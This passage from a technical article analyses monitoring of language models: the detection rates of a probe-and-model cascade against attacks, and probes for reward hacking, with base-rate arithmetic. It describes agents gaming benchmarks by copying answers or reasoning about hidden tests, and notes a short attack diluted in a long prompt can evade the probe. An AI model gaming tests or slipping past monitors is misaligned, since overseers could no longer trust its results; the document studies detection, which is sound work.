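The cascade then catches 60% + 0.9 × 35% = 91.5% of attacks and fires on 0.1% + 0.02 × 8% = 0.26% of harmless prompts, for an overall likelihood ratio of about 350. The ratio is 600 when the cascade fires on the probe alone and about 200 when the language model confirms the detection, so an operator should record which happened.

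The language model's error rates have to be measured on the uncertain prompts, which are probably harder than average. The language model also never receives the 5% of attacks that the probe scores below the lower threshold. If the probe averages its scores over a very long prompt, a short attack may fall below that threshold, and even a perfect language model could not catch it.

### Probes for reward hacking

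Reward hacking means satisfying the test or score that a model is trained on without doing the intended task, for instance by copying a leaked answer. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes that detect it. The researchers compared activations on simple, artificial code examples and used the difference of means as the direction for reward hacking. They report that their probes generalise well beyond the training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

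Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three common benchmarks for agents. At such base rates, even a weak detector is usually right when it fires. Suppose a probe fires on 90% of the hacks and 30% of the honest runs. When it fired, it would be right 75% of the time at a base rate of 50% and 99% of the time at a base rate of 96%. If only one run in 100 involved a hack, it would be right 3% of the time. To judge how the probes would do in a better-designed environment, we need their false-positive rate on honest runs, but a benchmark with a 96% hacking rate provides only four honest runs in every 100 from which to estimate it.

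The rate also depends on the definition of reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem independently, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can do either of the last two and still solve the task honestly.

Goodfire cites the internet texts that activate the direction most strongly as evidence that it represents a real concept. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test but not in ordinary use, and another describes a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. These examples support the topic reading, that the direction responds to text about gaming a measure, but they don't show that it fires only when the model itself is gaming one. An agent that honestly repairs a benchmark to prevent cheating would be a good hard negative, because its work concerns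 reward hacking but it isn't reward hacking itself.
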